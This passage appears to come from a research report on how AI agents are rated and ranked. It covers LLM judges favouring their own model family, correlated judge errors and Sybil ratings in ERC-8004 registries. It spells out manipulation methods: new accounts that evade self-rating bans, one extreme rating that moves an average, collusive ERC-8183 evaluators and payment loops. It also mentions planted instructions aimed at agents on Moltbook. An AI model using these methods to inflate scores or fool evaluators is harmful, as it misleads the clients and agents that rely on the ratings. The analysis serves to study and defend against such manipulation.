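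On average, the control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some large models still showed a substantial bias. In a repeat of the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 appeared to judge its own weak summaries more harshly than those of other models, but another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were weak.

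A judge that misses errors on tasks its own model cannot do can distort a ranking without favouring any agent. Suppose D's judge passes all correct work, half of the faulty work on those tasks, and a tenth of other faulty work. D runs on the same model as the judge, so all its failures are on those tasks. The judge therefore passes the 75% of D's work that is correct and half of the remaining 25%, for a total of 87.5%. Suppose another agent, on a different model, succeeds 80% of the time and has only a third of its failures on those tasks. The judge passes about 85% of its work and ranks it below D, even though it would treat the same mistake from either agent identically. The control used by Roytburg and colleagues would correctly show no self-preference here, but the ranking would still be wrong.

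### Judges related to the agent

A judge's preferences can benefit an agent even when the agent runs on a different model. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's output, and if the larger model later acts as judge, it may favour its "student". Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 as teachers. They had each teacher answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, and then had the teachers judge the copies against each other.

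The preference leakage score compares the win rates a student gets from two judges, its own teacher and the other student's teacher. If a student wins 60% of its comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% above that. The score averages this excess over the two students. Both judges grade the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality cannot by itself produce a positive score.

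| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These results are for students based on Mistral-7B, with GPT and Gemini models as judges. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the teachers, the score was close to zero. That could mean either that neither judge was biased or that they had similar preferences and favoured each other's students equally.

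The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the students learned from the teachers' preferences between pairs of answers instead of copying the teachers' answers. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' work, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. An operator therefore can't rule out leakage by asking the judge whether it recognises the author.

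Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism between model families using 194 prompts and four open families. Judges from every family compared every pair of candidate families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. To measure bias, they compared how different judges treated the same family, because the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others mostly reflects which family writes better answers. Measured by that gap, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 0.160, and Yi looked neutral, at −0.004.

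| Family of the candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

The average advantage was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. It was just as large after adjusting for two human annotators' preferences. The human check was imperfect because the annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the comparisons. The experiment also used older models and open-ended prompts.

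Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. Each judge assigned roughly twice the probability per token to answers from its own family, and adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This association does not prove that familiar wording causes the effect. Li and colleagues came closer to testing the cause by having another model rewrite the student models' answers. Removing differences in style or format roughly halved the leakage score between GPT and Gemini.

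### Why more ratings do not help

Suppose one agent is 0.05 worse than another on a scale from 0 to 1, but the judge favours it by 0.08. This is within the range that Awuni and colleagues found for model families, although they measured support in pairwise comparisons and not ratings. The worse agent's average will then tend to be 0.03 higher. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each agent has n of them, the worse agent ranks first with probability

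Φ(0.03 / (0.4 × √(2/n)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Ratings per agent | Worse agent first, biased judge | Worse agent first, impartial judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59% | 35% |
| 200 | 77% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 99% | below 0.01% |

More ratings reduce random error but not bias. With the biased judge, they make the wrong order almost certain. They also raise the scoring rule's confidence c from 0.87 at 20 ratings to 0.998 at 2,000, because c depends only on the amount of evidence. The average of 25 impartial ratings has a standard error of 0.4 / √25 = 0.08, so it estimates the favoured agent's quality about as well as an unlimited number of ratings from the biased judge.

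If the judge had favoured the worse agent by only 0.03, more ratings would have produced the correct ranking. A small bias therefore does the most harm when agents are similar in quality.

### When the judge writes the answer key

Suppose an evaluator writes a 100-question test, and its answer key has 20 wrong answers. Agent D runs on the same model as the evaluator and makes most of the same mistakes. Agent A runs on a different model and answers most of those 20 questions correctly.

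| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95 | 75 |
| Correct answers that the key marks wrong | 17 | 2 |
| Wrong answers that match the key | 2 | 16 |
| Final mark | 80 | 89 |

An agent's score is too high if it matches more of the answer key's mistakes than it avoids. A loses 15 points and D gains 14, which puts D first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in real test results. They graded models' answers to multiple-choice questions using another model's answers as the key. Each model used as the key overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

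These errors arise because models often choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On another, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Choosing a judge from another company therefore helps less if the judge and the model it scores are both accurate.

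Forecasting provides a further test because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research. That research didn't use the same questions, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more alike the models' errors are. Some of the models' correlation is also unavoidable, since an event that nobody expected gives every forecaster an error in the same direction.

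### One observation counted three times

Suppose a client sees a new agent succeed at one task and tells three other agents, each of which reports the success as its own rating. One rating would give the new agent a score of 0.54, but three give it 0.65, ahead of B at 0.63, even though B's score reflects ten separate tasks. Nobody lied, the ratings are recent, and the three raters may have different principals.

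Counting the observation three times also makes a relying agent overconfident. Suppose a success is twice as likely from a good agent as from a bad one, and the relying agent starts with even odds. One success raises the probability that the other agent is good to 67%. If the relying agent treats the three reports of that success as independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

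Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013) analyse this problem as "data incest" in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*. In their model, raters try to learn a fixed fact, such as the quality of a restaurant. Each rater makes its own noisy observation, uses Bayes' rule to combine it with what it has learned from others, and publishes a rating. In one example, a customer gives a restaurant a poor rating, which leads a second customer to do the same. The first customer takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor rating, so the first opinion counts twice.

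They represent the flow of information as a graph with a node for each rater at each point in time and an arrow wherever one rating reaches a later rater. A simplified example shows when a rater can remove the double counting. If evidence is measured in log odds, independent pieces add up. The first rater has evidence e₁, and two others read its report and add their own evidence, e₂ and e₃. A fourth rater that adds their two reports together gets 2e₁ + e₂ + e₃, which counts e₁ twice. If it has also seen the first report, it can subtract the extra e₁. Otherwise it cannot tell how much to subtract.

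Hamdi and Krishnamurthy prove which graphs allow exact removal and give an algorithm for the administrator of a reputation system. The administrator has to know who saw which rating, and the fact that the ratings are about must not change. A registry that stores only the ratings cannot apply the method, and the method would need extending to handle agents that change. The later *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) adds experiments with human subjects and extends the analysis to polls in which people report what their friends believe.

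The published score can also influence later ratings. Suppose C's first ten ratings average 0.95 although its true success rate is 0.60. If the next 30 raters report only what they saw, a plain average falls to about 0.69. If each rater instead reports the midpoint between its own experience and the current score, the average is still about 0.78. An LLM judge could be influenced in the same way if its prompt includes the agent's score, so the operator should leave the score out.

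### From rank to traffic to ratings

Even if raters never look at the score, the ranking affects how many ratings each agent gets. Suppose D ranks first and gets 40 calls a day, while A gets one. With a three-day half-life, D's effective evidence settles at about 173 and A's at about 4. If the judge passes 90% of D's work and A's clients accurately report that 95% of its work succeeds, D scores 0.89 and A scores 0.68.

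Replacing D's judge with an accurate one would lower D's score only to 0.74, so D would still rank above A. The lenient verdicts brought D more work and therefore more evidence, which keeps it ahead because the scoring rule discounts scores based on little evidence. Correcting the ranking would also require relying agents to send A more work. If a registry counts use itself as a sign of quality, this feedback loop can occur without ratings.

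Automatic rating can strengthen the loop. Chard and colleagues built an add-on for the coding assistant Claude Code that sends the details of each tool call, with an excerpt of the result, to a small judge model. The judge's rating goes to Cairn. A popular tool therefore receives many ratings from the same judge, and adding more of them doesn't remove the judge's bias.

### Popularity and judged quality on Moltbook

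Popularity may be a poor measure of quality. Chard and colleagues studied Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and sampled its 5,000 most active commenters. The model Gemma-4-31B graded about three comments from each, producing 14,966 ratings. An agent's average grade barely correlated with its karma, the platform's measure of standing (r = 0.02), or with its upvotes (r = 0.03). Median karma was 117 for agents with low grades and 116 for those with high grades.

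Chard and colleagues conclude that karma measures popularity and is almost no indication of the trustworthiness that the judge observes. The data show that the two measures differ, but not that the judge's is right. Nobody checked the grades against the results of any work, and good reasoning in a comment is different from reliability on a paid task. Three comments are also a small sample of an agent's behaviour, though sampling noise alone would not reduce a strong correlation to 0.02.

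To check the judge, a second model, Claude Sonnet, regraded 3,306 of the comments. The two judges' grades correlated at r = 0.85. They agreed almost perfectly on very good and very bad comments but differed by 0.23 on average near the middle of the scale. The judges are therefore least consistent on mixed work, where a careful verdict is most useful to a relying agent.

### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

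Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Suppose each judge's grade is the sum of the work's true quality, a taste that both judges share, and independent noise. If these vary independently with variances Q, T and N, the correlation between the judges is

(Q + T) / (Q + T + N)

and the correlation between either judge and the true quality is the square root of Q / (Q + T + N). When the judges agree at 0.85, quality and shared taste together make up 85% of the variance. If all of that is quality, each judge correlates with the truth at 0.92. If all of it is shared taste, the correlation with the truth is zero. Agreement can set an upper limit on accuracy in this model, but no lower limit.

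In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The panel was worth only about two independent judges, and its mistakes tended to go the same way. About half of the errors on the 51 items came from wrongly choosing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

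Agreement with people can also hide bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares the preferences of several LLM judges and finds, for instance, that three of four shared a bias related to response length that the fourth lacked. It warns that a single figure for accuracy against human preferences can obscure such differences. Two judges could each agree with people 80% of the time, but one might make scattered mistakes while the other consistently favours long answers and so systematically helps agents that write them.

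### Making automated judges usable

Automated judges are still worth having because most alternatives are slow, expensive or absent. According to Chard and colleagues, early reputation systems for web services never got past prototypes because too few people left ratings. A small judge can rate every call at negligible cost compared with the call, and it can give a reason for each verdict. It can also find problems nobody was looking for. On Moltbook, the judge flagged 18 attempts to plant instructions for other agents in comments.

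People also struggle to check agents' work. In a 2026 summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note that agents produce huge volumes of records and that evaluating several agents on one security benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. They add that automated evaluators need evaluation themselves, and argue that we might have more confidence in a result when evaluators with different approaches agree on it. Two judges reading the same answer use very similar approaches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a judge's reading of a program and an actual run of it. The reading and the run can fail for different reasons.

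Executable tests are the best check when the task allows them, because their results do not depend on how the answer is written. A test can run the program or look up whether the booking exists. But if the agent's own model misread the client's request and also wrote the test, the test may contain the same mistake and the faulty program may pass.

Operators can catch some faults, such as position bias, by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, the two orders give different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 50%. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma's verdict changed in 79% of cases, more than random error alone can explain. Counting such reversals as ties removes the effect of position, but also discards any real preference on those pairs.

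Asking the judge to reason before it answers is a less reliable remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects after applying their control, including more self-preference in Qwen models. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on comparisons that people had already judged, measuring how much more often the judge wrongly favoured its own student than it wrongly favoured the other model. The gap was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.7 after paraphrasing the answers and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. It fell to 7.3 when they adjusted the judge's scores using a separate set of examples.

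A registry can make a similar correction with a sample of tasks whose outcomes it knows. Let s be the share of correct work that the judge passes, f the share of faulty work that it passes, and m its overall pass rate for an agent. The agent's success rate is then

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

D's judge passed 90% of D's work. If the judge passes 98% of D's correct work and 66% of its faulty work in the sample, the corrected rate is (0.90 − 0.66) / (0.98 − 0.66) = 75%, which is D's true success rate.

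The sample has to come from the same pair of judge and agent, and Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating each pair separately. If the registry had calibrated the judge on unrelated agents and found that it passed only 30% of their faulty work, the same formula would have given D a success rate of 88%.

Calibration also magnifies random error. Dividing by 0.32 raises the standard error of D's 20 ratings from 0.07 to 0.21, before allowing for uncertainty in s and f. The registry would need about ten times as many ratings to restore the original precision, and it would have to recalibrate whenever the judge or the agent changed.

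## How common are these faults in registries now in use?

Registries on public blockchains are convenient to check for these faults because anyone can download every rating and see which account filed it. Xiong and colleagues examined ERC-8004 registries on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch to 13 May 2026. They collected the registrations and ratings, the files these linked to, and payments made with x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web requests in the digital currency USDC.

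| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that filed ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

A file counted as valid if it followed the ERC-8004 format. A declared service is an address in the file where other programs should be able to reach the agent. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the researchers counted declarations, so some of the addresses may not work.

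Many of the other entries are empty or copied. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a link to a file. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this is innocent, since platforms register agents in bulk for their users. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 newly registered agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

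Many ratings are for agents that nobody could have found through the registry. More than half of the rated agents on Ethereum and on Base had no readable file when the study ended, although some may have had one when they were rated.

### Four conditions for a usable average

ERC-8004's contract, the blockchain program that stores the ratings, can return a plain average of them. Xiong and colleagues tested this average against four conditions that any trustworthy score would have to meet, and it failed all four.

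An average is meaningful only if the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. Because clients choose their own tags, one agent's record can mix percentages, response times and yes-or-no answers. On Base, the 732 ratings tagged "revenues" average about 1,640, while all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" are 1. An agent rated 95 for quality and 1 for "reachable" (meaning yes) would average 48. Averaging each tag separately does not always solve the problem. Of the 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", half are 4 or lower and a quarter are 86 or higher, apparently because some clients used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale.

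A few hostile ratings should also not be able to move the average wherever the attacker likes. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to 0. The contract accepts such numbers, since its limit is 10^38 in either direction. A relying agent can stop this particular attack by ignoring values outside the range from 0 to 100.

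Each rating should reflect a real interaction, but 98.7% of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain came with neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. For some of these ratings, such evidence may have been in files that were no longer available. Among ratings whose files the researchers could retrieve, 95.4% on Ethereum and 98.7% on Base had neither.

Clients might have done business with an agent without including evidence of it in their ratings, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made an x402 payment to anyone. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The other reviewers may still have used the agents they rated, since a service may be free, a client may pay from one account and rate from another, and a program that only checks whether an agent responds has nothing to pay for.

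The last condition is that manipulation should cost more than it brings in. For the median agent, one top rating was enough to raise the average above 90. The median cost of that rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Among agents on Base with traceable x402 income, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, or 259 times the cost of the rating. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, and $0.70 would motivate few operators. The fees are too low to deter anyone, but the comparison does not explain why so many accounts filed ratings.

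### How a new account defeats the ban on self-rating

The contract enforces its ban on self-rating by comparing the address that submits a rating with the recorded addresses of the agent's owner and operators. An operator can evade this check by submitting the rating from a new account, which requires only a new key and enough money for the transaction fee.

Suppose C has 20 genuine ratings, of which 12 are 100 and 8 are 0, for an average of 60. Even if relying agents ignored all values above 100, C's operator could raise the average to 90 by adding 60 false ratings of 100, which would cost about 16 cents on Base or $3.30 on Ethereum. One new account could file all 60, because the contract does not limit how often an account rates the same agent. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

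Xiong and colleagues estimated how common such accounts are by checking who funded the reviewers. A new account normally needs some cryptocurrency to pay its first fee, and the ledger shows who sent it. The researchers traced each reviewer back to its original funder, sometimes through other reviewers, and flagged reviewers as Sybil identities if they had the same original funder. They then removed all of these reviewers' ratings.

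| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Another table in the same version of the paper gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the last row, so these figures are uncertain by a few percentage points.

### Does a shared funder mean a shared owner?

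Accounts with the same first funder may belong to one principal or to strangers. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency on an exchange, which sends it from a wallet that also serves thousands of other customers. Xiong and colleagues excluded first funders that were smart contracts, which removes some shared services. But exchanges usually pay out from ordinary accounts, and the paper describes no step that excludes exchange wallets or the ordinary accounts that platforms use to pay their users' first fees.

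If A's clients had all withdrawn their first funds from the same exchange, the filter would delete their ratings along with C's false ones. A and C would then both score 0.5, although A is far more reliable.

The ratings that cite a payment give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Base had 770 of them, and 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues point out that nobody verifies the payment field, so a reviewer can enter anything. But they also traced 668 of the cited payments to the escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a marketplace run by Virtuals Protocol. At least 611 of the flagged ratings must therefore cite a payment that somebody made. The reviewers may have copied other people's payments, or operators may have hired their own agents. Or a platform may have funded the accounts of genuine clients,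 in which case the filter removed some of the best-documented ratings on Base.

The accounts' behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. Independent clients are unlikely to behave this way. The test for shared funders does not cover these accounts because their money came through a contract. The test can therefore miss Sybil identities as well as flag innocent reviewers.

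On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. They filed 6,295 on their busiest day, and most of their ratings had the same value, 70. Software controlled by one principal probably filed these ratings, though not necessarily to deceive, since a monitoring service that checks many agents automatically might produce a similar pattern. A relying agent should still not treat such accounts as independent raters.

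### What the flagged ratings did to scores

The effect of flagged ratings on a score can be measured only for agents that also had other ratings. Among these agents, flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11.0 points on Ethereum (164 agents), but lowered them by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain (154 agents) and 0.2 points on Base (2,677 agents). The reduction on Base is 9.0 points in the paper's other table, so the size of the effect there is unclear. The tables agree on the direction of the effect for Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain.

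Flagged ratings that lower a score could be attacks on competitors, or they could be an accidental result of mixing rating scales. If most clients rate an agent around 90 and an automatic checker adds a 1 for "reachable", the average falls even though the 1 is a good report. The many ratings of 70 on BNB Smart Chain would also lower the average of any agent that other clients rated above 70.

On Ethereum, the increase was largest for agents that relying agents could hire. Of 253 rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 205 had at least one flagged rating. Among those that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the score by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers chose valuable targets. Agents with a service probably attract more ratings of every kind, which would help explain why so many had a flagged rating, but not why the flagged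 ratings were so much higher than the rest.

The study did not measure how well any agent worked, so none of this shows how often agents are mis-ranked. Some agents with bought ratings may be good, and removing those ratings could then make the ranking worse. Measuring mis-ranking would require giving the same tasks to agents with high and low scores and checking the results.

The study's closest test of accuracy compares agents registered on two chains. If scores reflected reliability, agents that scored high on one chain should usually score high on the other. The rank correlation was 0.05 for 159 agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for 28 agents on Ethereum and Base, neither significantly different from zero. However, nearly all the BNB Smart Chain scores in this comparison were between 90 and 100, which leaves little room for a correlation, and reviewers on different chains rated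 different qualities.

A later analysis of Ethereum data up to 9 June, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, finds that more active agents tend to have higher adjusted reputations. This could be because good agents attract more work, because high scores attract more work, or because operators generate both the activity and the ratings.

### Proposed changes to the standard

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to ERC-8004, some of which are easy to make. A standard test could distinguish working agents from reserved names. A list of tags could specify each tag's unit and range, so that software would average only ratings of the same kind. The contract could replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the extreme values), and limit how much each reviewer can contribute.

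These changes would stop a rating of −155,000 from deciding a score. They would do less against many false ratings that look ordinary, because a median follows the majority. If C's operator adds 60 ratings of 100 to 20 genuine ones, the median is 100. The researchers also want a default Sybil filter, with a limit on the total influence of accounts that share a funder. That limit would have the same problem with exchange wallets as their own test.

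They also propose that every rating refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least that summaries show how many do. Influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for instance by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer forfeits. They advise against carrying scores from one blockchain to another until each chain has better safeguards, because false ratings from the cheapest chain would spread to the rest. None of the proposals discounts ratings by age or records who graded the work.

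### Counts since May

The number of ratings has grown quickly, and a few accounts still write many of them. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* (2026) reports 374,082 ratings on Base by 28 July, three times the number in May. TrustAgent sells risk checks on agents, so it benefits if public ratings look unreliable, but it has published its counting program. By its count, 62 accounts had written 280,882 ratings of a single agent, about 75% of the total. Of the 11,040 reviewers, 89.6% had rated only one agent.

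The two counts are inconsistent. TrustAgent finds 93,200 ratings on Base in July, excluding that one agent, but Xiong and colleagues had already found 122,798 in May. Ratings stay on the ledger, so if both counts were right, that agent would have had at least 29,598 ratings by May. Xiong and colleagues report that no agent had more than 1,552. Either at least one count is incomplete, or the two define a rating differently.

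TrustAgent also applied its own Sybil filter to 150 agents and flagged only 8.8% of their 498 ratings. It attributes the gap from the earlier 92.6% to sampling agents rather than counting ratings, since a few heavily rated agents dominate the total. But Xiong and colleagues' result is just as high when counted by agent, as 96.2% of rated agents on Base had at least one flagged rating. The filters probably differ. If TrustAgent looked for shared funders only among reviewers of the same agent, it would seldom find any, because the median agent has just two ratings.

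The data vendor Aspern publishes running totals for ERC-8004 across many blockchains, which nobody else appears to have checked. At the start of December 2026, it counted 911,582 ratings, and ten addresses had written 34% of them. Of the 236,802 rated agents it counted, 217,859 (92%) had only one rater, so a relying agent cannot compare reviewers for them.

Payments might not be more independent evidence than ratings. Aspern reports that of the 97,593 addresses that had ever paid, 1,413 made 64% of the agent payments it recorded. Some of these 1,413 may be busy programs with real work to delegate, but *Anduin* (2026) points out that an operator can also raise its agent's usage ranking by moving money in a loop between its own accounts.

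*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what ratings contain. (The title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security.) The researchers found 980 ratings for the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum, and one account had filed 645 of those ratings. They could read the files attached to 219 ratings, which covered 12 agents. Two files contained a structured reference to a payment, and none had a task number in any of the fields searched.

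For two ratings, they did confirm that the reviewer had paid the agent's declared wallet, although one file named the wrong blockchain and neither identified the work being paid for. The results agree with the earlier study but do not independently confirm it, because the two papers share four authors and both use Ethereum's early records.

### Is the Validation Registry live?

In April, QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed ERC-8004's third registry, for independent checks, as running only on test networks while a working group finished the rules for checks by secure hardware. When ERC-8004's official code repository added the network 0G in June, the deployment included only the identity and reputation registries, according to 0G Labs (2026).

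Launching the Validation Registry would not by itself provide independent evidence. In the design described in QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), anyone can request a check of an agent and choose the validator. C's operator could therefore request a check of C from a validator it also controls. A relying agent would have to find out who requested the check and who controls the validator before giving the result any weight.

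### Who may judge a job?

Some marketplaces hold a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such jobs. The client creates a job, names one evaluator and deposits the payment. Once the agent has submitted its work, only the evaluator can approve or reject it. Approval releases the money to the agent, while a rejection or a missed deadline returns it to the client.

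The client may name itself as evaluator. This can be sensible, because the client knows what it wanted, but it also lets a dishonest client reject good work and get its money back. The evaluator can also be a program that checks a proof. When someone creates a job, the standard requires the contract to check that an evaluator is named and that the deadline is in the future. It does not require the contract to check that the evaluator and the agent have different owners, which would be hard to establish from addresses alone.

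C's operator could therefore open one account as client and another as evaluator, hire C, and approve whatever C submits, losing only the fees. Crapis and colleagues recommend recording each completed job as a positive signal for the agent in ERC-8004, so C would gain a good rating backed by a payment, a submission and a verdict, all from C's own operator.

*SoK* (2026), a different survey with the same short title, lists this kind of collusion among the possible threats to ACP and ERC-8183, along with bribery, large numbers of fake evaluators, and attackers who replace the chosen evaluator before the assignment takes effect. It does not count how many such attacks have occurred.

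Sun and colleagues tested the ERC-8183 contract on their own machines. The task was to compute a hash of a document, which has one correct answer. When the evaluator was an account with the power to approve work, the contract paid for all 12 faulty submissions. The researchers had arranged for the account to approve them, so the test confirms that the contract follows the evaluator's verdict without checking the result. It does not show that real evaluators approve all faulty work. When the evaluator was a program that verified the hash, the contract paid for none of the 12.

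Most tasks have no such check, and the evaluator may be a language model. Sun and colleagues tested this with 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 of the 72 answers below the pass mark and failed to approve 19 of the 48 above it. Requiring approval from a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, reduced the bad approvals only to 17. Gemma gave no usable verdict on two of the bad answers Qwen had approved, and it approved the rest. The models may make similar mistakes, or Gemma may just be lenient.

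These tests do not show how often evaluators in live markets are related to the client or the agent. In ACP, the evaluator is optional. Xiong and colleagues could not match the accounts that ACP pays to agents in ERC-8004, because none of the accounts were among the wallets the agents had declared. Use of ERC-8183 is also at an early stage. In the Ethereum forum discussion *ERC-8183*, one developer described another's system as the first they knew of in real use. The standard does not require clients to give up their choice of evaluator, but a participant in the same discussion described a system that does this by assigning evaluators through a weighted lottery and making them put up a deposit.

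### Stale ratings and related judges

Most of these measurements concern self-reported evidence, because the ledger shows who filed a rating and where their money came from. Stale ratings are harder to count. The ledger records when a client filed each rating, but these studies do not measure how many rated agents have changed since.

It is hard to tell from registration files whether an agent has changed. Only 3.1% of owners on Base, 0.2% on Ethereum and almost none on BNB Smart Chain made any recorded change more than a day after registering. The other owners' agents may have stayed the same, or the owners may have changed the software without updating the file. Many agents have gone offline or never worked. Aspern tested 2,088 hosts, the servers on which agents run, on 30 November 2026, and only 279 returned a successful response. It counts 17,109 agents whose host did not respond at all.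 Any good ratings these agents have are out of date, but Aspern's figures do not show how many have ratings.

Self-evaluated evidence is even harder to detect. ERC-8004 ratings need not name the grader, so an outsider cannot count how many agents had their work judged by their own model. The experiments on self-preference and shared errors show that such judging can distort scores, but they do not measure how often this happens in a registry.

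The ERC-8004 figures may also not apply to other directories. Many agents find tools through registries for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside software. If such a registry checks its publishers' identities or has no ratings, cheap new blockchain accounts would not help anyone manipulate it. The registry could still contain false descriptions and outdated entries.

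## What would independent evidence require?

A registry that deletes suspicious ratings still needs something to rank agents by. It could use verdicts from an outside evaluator, such as a testing company or an LLM judge that the rated agent's operator does not run. Such an evaluator may still be closely connected to the operator in other ways, and each kind of connection can distort the verdict differently.

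### Five separate conditions

Separate control means that no principal runs both the evaluator and the agent. The evaluator's pay, including the prospect of repeat business, must not depend on the verdict. Someone other than the rated party must select both the evaluator and the tasks, because an operator who picks the tasks can pick easy ones. Direct observation means that the evaluator sees the work or its effects instead of reading somebody's account of them. The evaluator should not make the same errors as the rated agent or other evaluators.

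An evaluator can meet any of these conditions and fail another:

| Condition met | Condition failed | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control | Pay | A testing company with no ties to C's operator tests C. The operator pays the fee and will hire the company again only if C passes. |
| Pay | Selection | The registry pays every tester the same fee, but C's operator chooses the tester and knows which one is lenient. |
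| Selection | Direct observation | The registry picks a tester at random, and the tester grades a log that C's operator wrote. |
| Direct observation | Unshared errors | A tester watches D do twenty new tasks, then grades the results with a judge that runs on D's model. |
| Unshared errors | Separate control | A judge on an unrelated model grades C, but C's operator owns the judge and can overrule it. |

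An evaluator's interests matter less when others can repeat the check. If a test gives the same result whoever runs it, a relying agent can accept results from the evaluated agent's own operator and repeat a few of the tests to verify them. The evaluator's interests matter much more for a judgement about the quality of a legal summary, because nobody can settle it by repeating the evaluation.

Independence also does not make an evaluator competent. A tester who watched the work and then tossed a coin would meet all five conditions.

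### How many judges is a panel worth?

A registry can ask several judges to grade the same work and average their grades. How much this helps depends on how far their errors coincide. Suppose each of n judges gives the true quality plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors it would be σ² divided by the number of judges. The panel is therefore worth

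n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges at ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or 1.8. As n grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges at ρ = 0.5 counts as more than two.

| Correlation ρ | 2 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The last row uses the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reported between the forecasting errors of three language models. At ρ = 0.5, a hundred judges are worth slightly less than two judges with unrelated errors. A registry with money for one more judge should therefore look for one that makes different mistakes from the others, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

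The formula covers only errors that vary from task to task. A constant bias that every judge shares does not lower the panel's value in the formula, and adding judges does not remove the bias.

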